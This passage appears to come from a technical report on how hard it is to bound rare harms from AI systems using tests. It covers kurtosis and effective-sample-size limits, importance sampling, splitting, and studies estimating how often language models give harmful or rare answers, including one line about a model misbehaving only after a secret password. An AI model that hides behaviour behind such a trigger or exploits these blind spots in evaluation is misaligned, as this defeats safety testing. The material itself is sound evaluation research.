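A developer could instead assume that the kurtosis is at most K. Kurtosis here is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by σ⁴. It is 3 for a normal distribution and 9 for an exponential one. A limit on kurtosis is useful because it doesn't depend on the unit of loss and lets the developer estimate σ from the test.

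*Can we have it all?* (Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch, 2025) uses such a limit to widen the usual normal-based interval enough to cover the largest possible gap between the distribution of the test average and a normal curve. One version of the correction is 0.469·K^(3/4)/√n. A two-sided 95% interval is the whole number line unless the correction is below 0.025.

With K = 9, this takes about 9,500 sessions. The payment assistant's kurtosis is about 1 divided by its harm rate, or 100,000, so its developer would need roughly 11 billion sessions to get any finite interval. A sharper version of the correction reduces that to about 2 billion at best. A test that large would contain about 20,000 thefts, enough that the developer would have little need for a sophisticated interval.

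For harms that either happen or don't, a limit on kurtosis also excludes many of the rare harms that the bound needs to cover. If K is 1,000, the harm must either never occur or occur in at least about one session in 1,000. Estimating K from the test fails just as estimating the skewness did. With billing errors added, a test without a theft shows a kurtosis of about 18 instead of the true 100,000.

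The Pareto example has neither finite variance nor finite kurtosis, so a developer would have to use a lower moment, such as the average of |X − μ|^(1 + b) for some b between 0 and 1. Lugosi and Mendelson report that median-of-means still works if this moment is finite, with an error that shrinks in proportion to n^(−b/(1 + b)). *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues, 2015) proves that no estimator can improve on this error by more than a constant factor.

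When b = 1, the variance is finite, and halving the error takes four times as much data. With a tail index of 1.1, b must be below 0.1, and halving the error takes more than 2,000 times as much data. If b = 0.05 and the developer knows the exact value of the moment, the margin for 10,000 losses is about $140,000, although the true average is $11,000. Devroye and colleagues' lower limit implies that no estimator could guarantee an error below about $16,000 for every distribution with the same moment.

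### Effective sample size

*Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud, 2026) measures more directly how much a test can reveal about the spread of the losses, using a share between 0 and 1. The paper calls this share α, but this report calls it ρ to avoid confusion with the tail index.

Write each loss as a number of standard deviations from the mean, ξ = (X − μ)/σ, so that ξ² averages 1. Then ρ is the largest γ for which

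E[ξ² · 1(ξ² ≤ nγ/ln(1/δ))] ≥ γ.

1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the left side is the share of the variance that comes from losses below a cutoff. Losses above the cutoff may be too rare for a test of n sessions to include, so ρ is roughly the share of the variance that the test can be relied on to show. Hammouda and colleagues call nρ the *effective sample size*.

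For the payment assistant and 10,000 sessions, a theft lies 316 standard deviations from the mean, so its ξ² is about 100,000. The cutoff can't exceed 3,338, which excludes thefts. The remaining sessions account for only 1/100,000 of the variance, so ρ is 0.00001 and the effective sample size is 0.1. Adding billing errors raises the effective sample size only to about 0.2, even though the test would then record about 500 harms. Thefts fall below the cutoff once the test reaches about 300,000 sessions. ρ then jumps to 1, and the effective sample size rises from 3 to 300,000. A clean test also needs about 300,000 sessions to rule out this assistant's harm rate of 1 in 100,000.

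The developer has to supply a lower limit on ρ and then builds the interval in three steps:

1. Estimate the average loss with median-of-means.
2. Split the same data into blocks, calculate the average squared deviation from that estimate in each block, and take the median. The square root of this median, σ̂, serves as the estimate of σ.
3. Add and subtract 5σ̂√(ln(1/δ)/(nρ)).

The second step can underestimate the variance badly, because most blocks may contain none of the large losses. Hammouda and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimated variance is at least ρ/4 times the true one and at most ten times as large. Dividing by ρ in the third step makes up for the possible underestimate. The length of the interval is then at most a constant times

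σ√(ln(1/δ)/(nρ)),

provided that nρ is at least a constant times ln(1/δ). If ρ is 0.01, the interval is ten times as long as it would be for losses with ρ = 1 and the same σ. When ρ is below about ln(1/δ)/n, even the best interval has a length of about σ, and a longer test doesn't shorten it as long as ρ stays below that level.

This result falls between two older ones. When σ is known, the best interval's length is proportional to σ√(ln(1/δ)/n). Bahadur and Savage showed that no useful interval exists when σ is unknown and nothing else is assumed. Devroye and colleagues had already covered one intermediate case, in which the averages of moderately large blocks fall on each side of the true mean at least a third of the time. The payment assistant doesn't meet that condition, because about 97% of blocks of 3,300 sessions contain no theft and average $0.

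### Why a test cannot reveal ρ

Hammouda and colleagues prove that it is impossible to estimate ρ from the test and choose the interval accordingly. Their proof uses two systems that behave identically except in a rare event.

Suppose two trading agents lose $500 on average in ordinary sessions, and these losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $100. The first agent has only ordinary sessions. The second loses an extra $80,000 in an average of 1.5 sessions per 10,000, which raises its average loss to $512 and its standard deviation to nearly $1,000. Its ρ is about 0.01, while the first agent's is close to 1.

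In 22% of tests with 10,000 sessions, the second agent's rare loss doesn't occur, and its data look exactly like the first agent's. A valid 95% interval may miss the second agent's average of $512 in at most 5% of all its tests. Even if all of those misses fell in tests without the rare loss, the interval would still have to include $512 in 78% of those tests. Because the data are the same, it must also include $512 in at least 78% of the first agent's tests. It must include the first agent's average of $500 in at least 95% of them, so in at least 73% it includes both values and is $12 or longer.

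The usual normal-based interval for the first agent would be about $4 long. A method that estimated ρ from the data would produce this short interval for the first agent, whose data look normally distributed, but also for the second agent in 22% of its tests. The developer can safely use the short interval only if they know in advance that the agent has no such rare event.

Hammouda and colleagues point out that mixtures like this occur in practice, for example in insurance portfolios with extremely rare catastrophic claims. In their example, a test of 200 items includes about three from the rare group on average. Those items belong to the population, so an analyst who removes them as outliers changes the average being estimated.

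The simulations compare the new interval with Student's t and with the method of Devroye and colleagues, on mixtures whose ρ is about 1, 0.25 and 0.1. When ρ was about 1, the new interval was about as long as that of Devroye and colleagues, and both kept their stated coverage. As ρ fell, both older methods missed the true average more often than they should, while the new interval became longer and kept its coverage.

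The results are good evidence against using the t-test on such data, but weaker evidence for the new interval. The researchers set its constants by simulation in the easy case and used about 29 blocks at 95% confidence, whereas their proof requires at least 450. They also ran the method on the assumption that ρ was at least 0.25 in every case, which was false when ρ was 0.1. The coverage held anyway, so the interval had some slack in these mixtures, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will hold elsewhere.

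### What kind of assumption could be defended

Every assumption discussed so far fails if the distribution includes a sufficiently rare and large loss, which a test will probably miss. Data can therefore refute a limit on variance or kurtosis, but can't confirm one. Hammouda and colleagues' variance estimate has the same asymmetry. It gives a lower limit on σ for any distribution with finite variance, but gives an upper limit only if the developer already has a lower limit on ρ.

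The developer has to find support for an assumption outside the test, and some assumptions are easier to connect with knowledge of the system than others. In *Visible Tails*, Do and Nguyen (2026) propose one that relates rare events to ordinary ones. They study programs that repeatedly choose among options with unknown rewards, but their condition can also describe losses. It requires that if someone removes any set of outcomes with a small total probability p, the amount those outcomes contributed to the average is at most a fixed multiple of √(p·v), where v is the variance of the remaining outcomes. This means that a system with very large losses must also have fairly large losses that are more common.

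The Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.1 satisfies this condition with a multiple of about 10, even though its variance is infinite. No multiple works for the payment assistant, because removing the thefts leaves no variance. With billing errors added, the multiple would have to be about 290. The condition might suit a trading agent whose disasters are larger versions of its everyday losses, but not an assistant with one isolated fault. The developer must again choose the multiple without help from the data. Do and Nguyen prove that the problem they study has no fully satisfactory solution when the multiple is unknown. Fitting a curve to the largest observed losses and extending it also assumes that rare events are related to more common ones.

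### Total wealth or population as the maximum

Total wealth and population limit real losses, so the theorem never strictly applies. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) makes the same point mathematically, noting that a known finite range removes the Bahadur–Savage obstacle.

When the maximum is this large, even the best interval is too wide to be useful. If the maximum is the world's wealth, roughly $500 trillion, the 3M/n bound on the average harm is $150 billion a session after 10,000 clean sessions and still $1.5 billion after a million. Lowering it to $10 would take 150 trillion clean sessions, or nearly five million years at one session per second. If the maximum is instead the deaths of all 8 billion people, the bound is 2.4 million deaths a session after 10,000 clean sessions and 24 after a billion.

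A cap at this level also has little effect on a heavy tail. If no loss in the Pareto example can exceed $500 trillion, the true average falls only from $11,000 to about $10,300. About 40% of that average still comes from losses above $4.3 million, roughly the largest loss that a test of 10,000 would contain. The cap makes the variance finite, but still too large to give a useful bound.

To get a useful bound from a maximum loss, the developer needs a much smaller, enforced maximum, such as the payment limit on an account. Without one, the developer can still apply the zero-failure bound to losses above a chosen amount, such as $1 million. This bounds how often such losses occur, but not how much harm they would do.

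## Making rare harms appear more often in tests

Ruling out a harm rate of p takes about 3/p clean sessions because the tester has to wait for harms to occur at their natural rate. A tester who controls the test can often make harms more common and then correct the result for the change. The two standard ways of doing this, importance sampling and multilevel splitting, can estimate rates far below what an ordinary test could detect, but getting an upper confidence bound from them is much harder.

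### Importance sampling

Suppose the payment assistant's thefts all start with a fraudulent invoice. One real session in 1,000 contains such an invoice, and the assistant pays one in 100 of them, so the harm rate is 1 in 100,000, as before. If the tester puts a fraudulent invoice into half of 10,000 test sessions, the test will contain about 50 thefts instead of 0.1.

The altered mix of sessions is called the *proposal distribution*. To correct for it, the tester gives each session an *importance weight*, which is the session's probability in real use divided by its probability under the proposal. A session with a fraudulent invoice has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and any other session has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The estimated harm rate is the total weight of the harmful sessions divided by the number of sessions, which is 50 × 0.002/10,000, or 1 in 100,000.

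In general, write p(x) for the probability of session x in real use and q(x) for its probability under the proposal. Let h(x) be 1 if the session causes harm and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate from n sessions is

(1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ).

Each term has the expected value

Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x) = Σ p(x) · h(x),

where the sums run over all possible sessions. The right side is the true harm rate. Because q cancels, the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repeated tests equals the true rate. The only condition is that the proposal gives some probability to every harmful session that could occur in real use. Replacing h(x) with the session's loss gives an unbiased estimate of the average loss.

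The choice of proposal determines how much the estimate varies from test to test. An ordinary test would need 5 million sessions to contain 50 thefts, so this proposal is about 500 times more efficient. The ideal proposal would generate only harmful sessions, in the same proportions as in real use. Every weight would then equal the harm rate, so one session would give the exact answer. But the tester would already have to know the harm rate to calculate that weight.

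### Multilevel splitting

Splitting reaches a rare harm through a series of less rare steps. The tester needs a score s that rises as a session gets closer to harm. For the payment assistant, it might rise when the assistant accepts an invoice from an unknown sender, and again when it accepts a changed account number. With levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, where reaching L_K means harm, the harm rate is a product of conditional probabilities:

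P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1)).

The tester runs a batch of sessions and records the share that reach the first level, then copies the sessions that reached it, continues each copy with fresh randomness, and records the share that reach the next level. If there are five levels and a tenth of the sessions at each stage reach the next level, the harm rate is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000.

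*Sequential Monte Carlo* methods work this way. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) approximates the relative variance of the estimate as the sum of (1 − p_k)/(p_k·m) over the levels, where p_k is the chance of passing level k and m is the number of sessions at each level. With five levels, 1,000 sessions at each, and a 10% chance of passing each level, the typical error is about 21%. An ordinary test would need about 2.2 million full sessions to match the precision of these 5,000 partial ones.

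This calculation assumes that the sessions at each level are independent, although copies of the same session share a history. The tester also needs to be able to restart the system from the middle of a session. Some versions are slightly biased. The one described in *Rare event probability estimation for groundwater inverse problems* (2024) tends to give estimates that are a little too high, but this bias becomes negligible compared with the random error as the number of runs increases.

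### Tests on small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods in a setting where they could check the estimates. They used three small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with one, two and four layers. Each input was a string of random *tokens* (words or pieces of words) from one of eight distributions, such as English words or Python code. The model always gave its most probable next token, so the randomness came only from the input. The rare event was a particular token appearing as the output, a harmless stand-in for a harmful answer.

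Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and input distribution to find the true rate at which the model output each token. They then selected 256 tokens with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, which is too few for ordinary sampling to be very useful.

One importance-sampling method, which changed the probability of each input token separately, worked better on the smaller models. Another moved through the possible inputs by changing one token at a time, so it could account for interactions between tokens, and it worked better on the larger models.

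Wu and Hilton compared these with *activation extrapolation*, which records the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the event. It doesn't look for inputs that cause the event. The better version splits each internal state into two parts and treats them as independent. Recombining the parts turns n real states into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 states would give about 4.3 billion.

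Both importance-sampling methods were more accurate on average than either form of extrapolation. However, importance sampling estimates a probability of zero if it never finds an input that triggers the event. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a given hash, but it is easy to calculate the probability of getting that hash by treating the output as random. A model that misbehaves only after a secret password would be similarly difficult for importance sampling.

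The comparison also makes all the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice. The scoring rule can't handle an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester wouldn't have those rates in practice. They propose a score that needs no such adjustment and a splitting method that works on the model's internal values. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, their method beat the n² extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model.

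When the score penalised low estimates heavily, extrapolation could perform best because it tends to overestimate. This tendency is useful for a safety assessment, but it doesn't make the estimate an upper confidence bound. The overestimation comes from treating two parts of the model's state as independent when they aren't, and no theorem gives the size of the resulting error or guarantees that it is always upward. Parulekar and Liu's own method also samples from a fitted distribution of internal values, so its accuracy depends on the fit.

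### Repeated sampling of the same query

Larger models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so a model can refuse a query many times and then give a harmful answer. A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied this probability in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark without any special wording to get around the models' safety training. For each request, they first recorded the answer produced by always taking the most probable token, and then sampled 10,000 answers.

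| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second column depends heavily on the accuracy of the model that judged the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of requests that never produce harm would still appear in that column. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms were rarer for that model, at most about 1 in 50,000. If the judge were equally reliable on the two Llama models and Qwen, false alarms would explain only a small part of their figures. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

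Generating ten thousand answers per request takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used importance sampling to reduce the number. They sampled answers from a less safe version of the same model, made by adjusting its internal activations. To keep the samples close to what the original model would produce, they can blend the two models' probabilities for each token or switch to the original model partway through an answer. They chose the settings for each tested model using a tenth of the requests.

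The weights are easy to calculate because a language model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its weight is its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the proposal.

With this method, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the results of ordinary sampling. They could estimate elicitation probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from ordinary sampling would include a harmful one only about 5% of the time. The method also worked for answers with made-up facts and for excessive agreement with the user.

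The evidence for the estimates is good at elicitation probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 or higher, but there is little evidence at lower ones. The researchers compared their estimates with those from 10,000 ordinary answers, but left out requests for which the ordinary answers contained no harm. This excluded most requests with much lower probabilities, where a failure would be hardest to notice. Some of their estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion for a request to Phi-4. Confirming that the probability is no higher than that would take about 600 billion ordinary answers with no harm.

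When another model reworded that request 25 times without trying to get around the safety training, the worst version had an estimated 1.5 in 1,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer. This difference of more than eight orders of magnitude shows that one query's result is a poor guide to similar queries. Rewording also mattered in ordinary sampling. With 100 answers per request, Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to 5% of requests in their original wording and 31% in their worst rewording. Angell and colleagues also use their estimates to forecast the worst result among unseen queries, which requires further assumptions.

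### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a less safe version of a model, but without weights. They blend the two models' scores for each next token in different proportions and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. On a logarithmic scale, compliance fell roughly in a straight line as the blend approached the real model, so they extend the line to estimate the real model's rate. If compliance were 10% with 60% of the real model in the blend, 1% with 70% and 0.1% with 80%, the estimate for the real model would be 1 in 100,000.

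The method was tested on Qwen 3 4B with requests from the HarmBench benchmark that the model had refused 100 times in a row. The goal was to find which of these requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling.

The test gives only limited support for a safety claim, for two reasons. It scored methods on how well they ranked the requests, so a method whose estimates were all ten times too low would have scored just as well. The straight-line method also beat a version of importance sampling that used the less safe model without the tuning that reduced errors in Angell and colleagues' experiments. Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere. A harm that doesn't become more common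 as the model becomes less safe would have no effect on the line until it was too late to measure.

### Searching the tail of a model's answers

Other researchers sample the rare answers without building a separate unsafe model. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. One of their rare events was a story that is very hard to read, as measured by a formula based on word and sentence length. All the stories continued the same opening.

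Their method starts with one story, cuts it at a random point, and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new ending using a rule that favours higher scores. Over many steps, this samples stories from a distribution tilted towards high scores. The researchers used several strengths of tilt and combined the results with weights that undo the tilt.

About 8 million stories made this way took roughly as many tokens as 4.2 million longer ones from ordinary sampling, but reached much further into the tail. The lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* estimates that the rarest properties have a probability of one in a hundred trillion. Many of the hardest texts were long repetitions of a syllable, unlike anything in the training data. The computation would be small for a large company, since the roughly one billion tokens involved are less than three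 seconds' worth of the 10^15 tokens a month that Google reports for Gemini.

Dorman and colleagues trust some of their tail estimates only to the right order of magnitude, because doubling the number of steps changed those estimates by nearly their own size. They also warn that their 96% intervals may not contain the true value 96% of the time. The intervals come from bootstrapping the separate runs, which can't account for a kind of text that none of the runs reached.

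Their method also needs a score that changes gradually. Reading difficulty works, but whether a payment goes to a fraudster has only two possible outcomes. For such harms, the tester has to invent a substitute score that rises before the harm occurs. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) applies a method called *twisted sequential Monte Carlo* to language models. In this method, a trained predictor estimates from an unfinished answer how the whole answer will score, so that the computer can concentrate on promising beginnings. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) cites a newer method, called adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo, that combines such predictors with levels like those used in splitting. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box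 Language Models* (2026) applies splitting to prompts and answers together, without access to the model's internals.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes every token from the real model and changes only which unfinished answers to continue. Suppose the method starts 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000. After a few tokens, the model's internal state suggests that 10 of them might become harmful. The method might replace these 10 with 500 copies in total, each with a weight of 0.00002, and reduce the other 990 to 500, each with a weight of 0.00198. Each group's total weight stays the same. If five of the 500 copies end in harm and no other answer does, the estimated elicitation probability is 5 × 0.00002, or 1 in 10,000.

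Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however the method sorts the answers. But if the model also causes a different harm in one answer in 100,000, and that harm can't be predicted from the early tokens, it will appear among the 500 unsuspicious answers in no more than about one run in 200. When it does, it adds 0.00198 to the estimate, about 200 times its true rate. In the other runs it adds nothing, so the estimate is nearly always too low even though it is unbiased.

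### A harm the proposal misses

The same thing can happen with importance sampling, and the resulting estimate can look very precise. Suppose an assistant has two faults. Fault A makes it pay fraudulent invoices, and fault B makes it misread an account number and send money to a stranger. The tester's proposal adds many fraudulent invoices but happens to leave out almost all the documents that trigger fault B.

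| | Fault A | Fault B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate in real use | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Probability under the proposal | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Weight of each harmful session | 0.00001 | 10,000 |
| Expected number in 10,000 sessions | 1,000 | 0.00001 |

The true harm rate is the sum of the two, or 11 in a million. A test of 10,000 sessions will almost certainly contain about 1,000 harms from fault A and none from fault B, so the estimate will be about 1 in a million, with a standard error of only 3%. Student's t would put the 95% upper bound at about 1.05 in a million. The estimate is therefore about 11 times too low, and the bound is more than 10 times too low.

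In one test out of 100,000, fault B does appear. Its weight of 10,000, divided by the 10,000 sessions, adds 1 to the estimate, so the tester would conclude that nearly every session causes harm. These rare, extreme overestimates make the estimate correct on average.

After a clean test of the payment assistant, the tester at least knows that the data contain no harms. Here the tester has 1,000 harms, and running the test again gives almost the same answer. An ordinary test of 10,000 sessions would probably be clean and give a weak upper bound of 1 in 3,300, but that bound would be valid.

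With a language model, the developer can't easily tell whether the proposal has this problem. For example, a model modified to refuse less should comply with harmful requests more often, but the developer has no particular reason to expect it to misread account numbers more often. The change could even make some faults rarer.

### Heavy-tailed weights

A proposal can cause similar trouble without missing any harm entirely. An answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token, and a product of many varying ratios is occasionally enormous. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a variance of 0.1. After 100 tokens, the logarithm of the weight is roughly normal with a variance of 10. Weights must average 1 over all answers, but a typical weight is about 0.007. Half of the average comes from weights above 148, which occur in one answer out of 1,300.

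With 200 tokens, half of the average comes from weights above 22,000, which occur in one in 260,000 answers. A test with a few thousand answers would most likely contain none of them. If harmful answers have similarly spread-out weights, the estimated harm rate will usually be too low, as the test average was for Pareto losses.

One safeguard is to mix the real model into the proposal. If the real model makes up a share α of the mixture at each token, the ratio of its probability to the proposal's can't exceed 1/α for any token. Angell and colleagues mix the models this way so that the proposal can produce every answer the real model can. But the limit applies to each token, so an answer of T tokens can still have a weight of up to (1/α)^T. Even if the real model makes up 90% of the mixture, the limit is (1/0.9)^100, or about 38,000, for 100 tokens and nearly 10^23 for 500.

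Switching to the real model early in the answer helps much more, because every later ratio is exactly 1. If the tester switches after ten tokens of the same 90% mixture, no weight can exceed 2.9. The tester could also choose between the two models once per answer, using the real model for half of the answers. Weights calculated from this overall mixture can't exceed 2.

A reviewer can ask for the average weight of all the answers in the test, harmful or not. It should be close to 1, and an average far below 1 suggests the test has missed some answers with very large weights. But this check wouldn't reveal fault B, because missing it lowers the expected average by only 1 part in 100,000.

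### When the result gives an upper bound

Each session's weight times its harm indicator is between 0 and W, where W is the largest weight that any harmful session could have. The bounds for losses with a known maximum therefore apply, with W in place of M. If no harm appears in n sessions, a valid 95% bound based only on these numbers can't be lower than about 3W/n. In ordinary sampling every weight is 1, which gives the usual 3/n.

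| Test of 10,000 sessions or answers with no harm | W | 95% upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 1 | 1 in 3,300 |
| Fraudulent invoices in half of the sessions, if thefts can also happen without one | 2 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Fraudulent invoices in half of the sessions, if thefts can't happen without one | 0.002 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 90% of the real model at each of 100 tokens | 38,000 | none below 100% |

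The second and third rows describe the same test, and the thousandfold difference between them comes from an assumption about where thefts can start. If the developer can establish that a theft requires a fraudulent invoice, and knows how often these arrive, importance sampling gives a far better bound than ordinary testing. Even if the test contained the expected 50 thefts, the average loss would be at most about $13 a session with 95% confidence. The true average is $10, and an ordinary test that found no thefts gives a bound of $300.

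An engineer might establish this by building the payment system so that only an invoice can trigger a payment to a new account. In general, the upper bound improves on ordinary testing only if the proposal makes every possible harm more likely, including harms nobody has thought of. It is hard to see how a developer could show this for a language model that can produce any text. With the token-by-token mixture in the last row, a developer would need about 11 billion clean answers to lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, compared with 300,000 under ordinary sampling.

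### Proven lower bounds

Lower bounds don't have this problem. By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate that can't be negative exceeds 20 times the true rate in at most 5% of tests, so one twentieth of the estimate is a valid 95% lower bound for any proposal. In the example with two faults, this bound would usually be about 1 in 20 million, which is far below the true rate but still correct, because overlooking fault B can only make a lower bound looser.

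*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* goes further and gives lower bounds that hold with certainty for a given query and judge. It treats all possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. The probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities along the way. An algorithm searches for branches that lead to harm and adds up their probabilities. Because the total includes only the harmful branches found, it can't exceed the true elicitation probability, however poor the search.

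With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the search proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 4 in 10 million for one harmful request to Llama 3.2 3B, and at least 2 in 100 trillion for another request to Phi-4. These figures apply when the model chooses among its ten most probable tokens at each step. In one experiment, the search found a token that the model rarely chose but that led to harmful answers when it did. Ordinary sampling would be very unlikely to find such a path.

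Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harm in either case and gave upper bounds of 5% and 26%. These bounds are high partly because 1,000 tokens are enough for at most a few dozen answers. A larger budget would lower them, but only in inverse proportion to the number of harmless answers.

A search of the tree can't do the same for upper bounds. The method assumes that once an unfinished answer is harmful, every continuation is harmful too, so the computer can count a whole branch as soon as it finds harm. But an answer that begins harmlessly can still turn harmful later, so to prove that the elicitation probability is below 1 in 100,000, the search would have to follow answers to their ends until it had cleared 99.999% of the total probability. If each token were as uncertain as a coin toss, there would be about 10^30 equally likely answers of 100 tokens.

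## Limiting the average of the worst outcomes

Instead of changing which sessions are tested, as importance sampling does, a developer can change the target from the average loss over all sessions to the average over only the worst outcomes. A catastrophe has little effect on the overall average because harmless sessions vastly outnumber it. Averaging only the worst outcomes works well for training a system, but it doesn't make it any easier to certify a bound on rare harms.

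### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

The *tail fraction* f is a small share of sessions, such as 0.1%. The *value at risk* (VaR) is the smallest loss that at most a fraction f of sessions exceed. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction f of sessions. A tail fraction of 0.1% corresponds to the 99.9% level. Some papers report the tail fraction and others report the level, so a "CVaR at 0.9" can mean the average over the worst 90% of sessions or the worst 10%.

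An assistant that overcharges customers by $50 in every fifth session has the same average loss as the payment assistant, $10. In the worst 0.1% of sessions, the average loss is $50 for the overcharging assistant and $10,000 for the payment assistant. A million sessions with the payment assistant would include about ten thefts, so the worst 1,000 sessions would lose about $10 million in total.

The payment assistant's VaR at this level is $0, because fewer than 0.1% of sessions end in a theft. It would still be $0 if each theft cost a billion dollars, but CVaR reflects the size of the losses beyond the threshold.

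R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published the standard formula for CVaR in 2000:

CVaR = min over c of { c + E[(X − c)₊]/f },

where X is the loss and (X − c)₊ is the amount by which it exceeds c, or zero if it doesn't. Raising c by $1 adds $1 to the first term and takes about P(X > c)/f dollars off the second. This lowers the total as long as more than a fraction f of sessions exceed c, so the minimum is at the VaR. The formula then adds the average excess in the worst sessions to the VaR, which gives their average loss. For any fixed c, the expression is an ordinary average, so a training algorithm can adjust c and the model together.

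### CVaR as a training objective

If a designer limits only the average of a non-negative cost to B, the CVaR of the worst fraction f can be as high as B/f. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) use this comparison in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* to argue for limiting CVaR directly. If their cost limit of 25 per episode applied only to the average, the worst tenth of episodes could average 250. Their algorithm had the lowest cost in 7 of 10 simulated control tasks, although it also changed other parts of the training. It sets its safety penalty from the CVaR of recent episodes, so an accident too rare to appear among them doesn't affect the penalty.

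CVaR also makes it harder for harmless answers to offset harmful ones. In the earlier example based on HC-RLHF, ordinary answers had a cost of −5. A catastrophic answer that occurred once in 100,000 answers needed a cost of about 500,000 to raise the average to zero, but it needs only about 495 to raise the 99.9% CVaR to zero. That is still far more than a cost model trained on pairwise comparisons would plausibly assign.

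The choice of objective can make a large difference to the finished model. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a small model, Pythia-70M, to continue prompts without toxic language. They compared versions trained on different tail fractions, using a classifier that scores toxicity from 0 to 1:

| | Average toxicity, worst 80% | Average toxicity, worst 20% |
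|---|---|---|
| Trained on the worst 10% | 0.086 | 0.105 |
| Trained on the worst 90% | 0.094 | 0.292 |

The two models look almost equally safe on the broad average, but one is nearly three times as toxic in its worst fifth.

Liu and colleagues' main contribution is a single model whose tail fraction the user can choose after training. They trained it on five fractions from 10% to 90% and tested it on the four in between. For the worst 20%, its average toxicity was 0.105, compared with 0.104 for a model trained separately for that fraction and 0.460 for the original model. They prove that the training converges under certain assumptions, but the proof gives no upper bound on the harm the model will do.

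The training objective also calculates CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts. This limits harms that occur in only some of the model's possible answers to a prompt. But if one prompt in 100,000 always leads to the same disaster, that prompt's CVaR equals the size of the disaster, and averaging over prompts dilutes it as much as an ordinary average would.

### Harms rarer than the tail fraction

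Suppose that losses are never negative and that the harm rate p is at most f. Then

CVaR = μ/f,

where μ is the average loss. The worst fraction f of sessions includes every harmful one, and harmless sessions fill the remaining places. All the harm is therefore averaged over a fraction f of the sessions instead of all of them.

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula confirms this. At c = 0, it gives μ/f. Raising c above zero adds c to the first term and lowers E[(X − c)₊] by at most c·p, because only a share p of sessions have any loss to reduce. The total therefore increases by at least c(1 − p/f), which is not negative. Lowering c below zero by an amount d changes the total by d/f − d, which is also not negative, so μ/f is the minimum.

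For the payment assistant, the 99.9% CVaR is the average loss of $10 divided by 0.001, or $10,000. This figure is larger than the average, but the theft is no easier to observe. In 90.5% of tests with 10,000 sessions, no theft occurs and the measured CVaR is $0. For harms this rare, limiting the 99.9% CVaR to $10,000 is the same requirement as limiting the average loss to $10.

CVaR at this level also can't distinguish between rare harms of very different sizes. The following three systems all have an average loss of $10:

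| Harm | CVaR, worst 0.1% | CVaR, worst 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 once in 2,000 sessions | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| $1 million once in 100,000 sessions | $10,000 | $1 million |
| $10 billion once in a billion sessions | $10,000 | $10 million |

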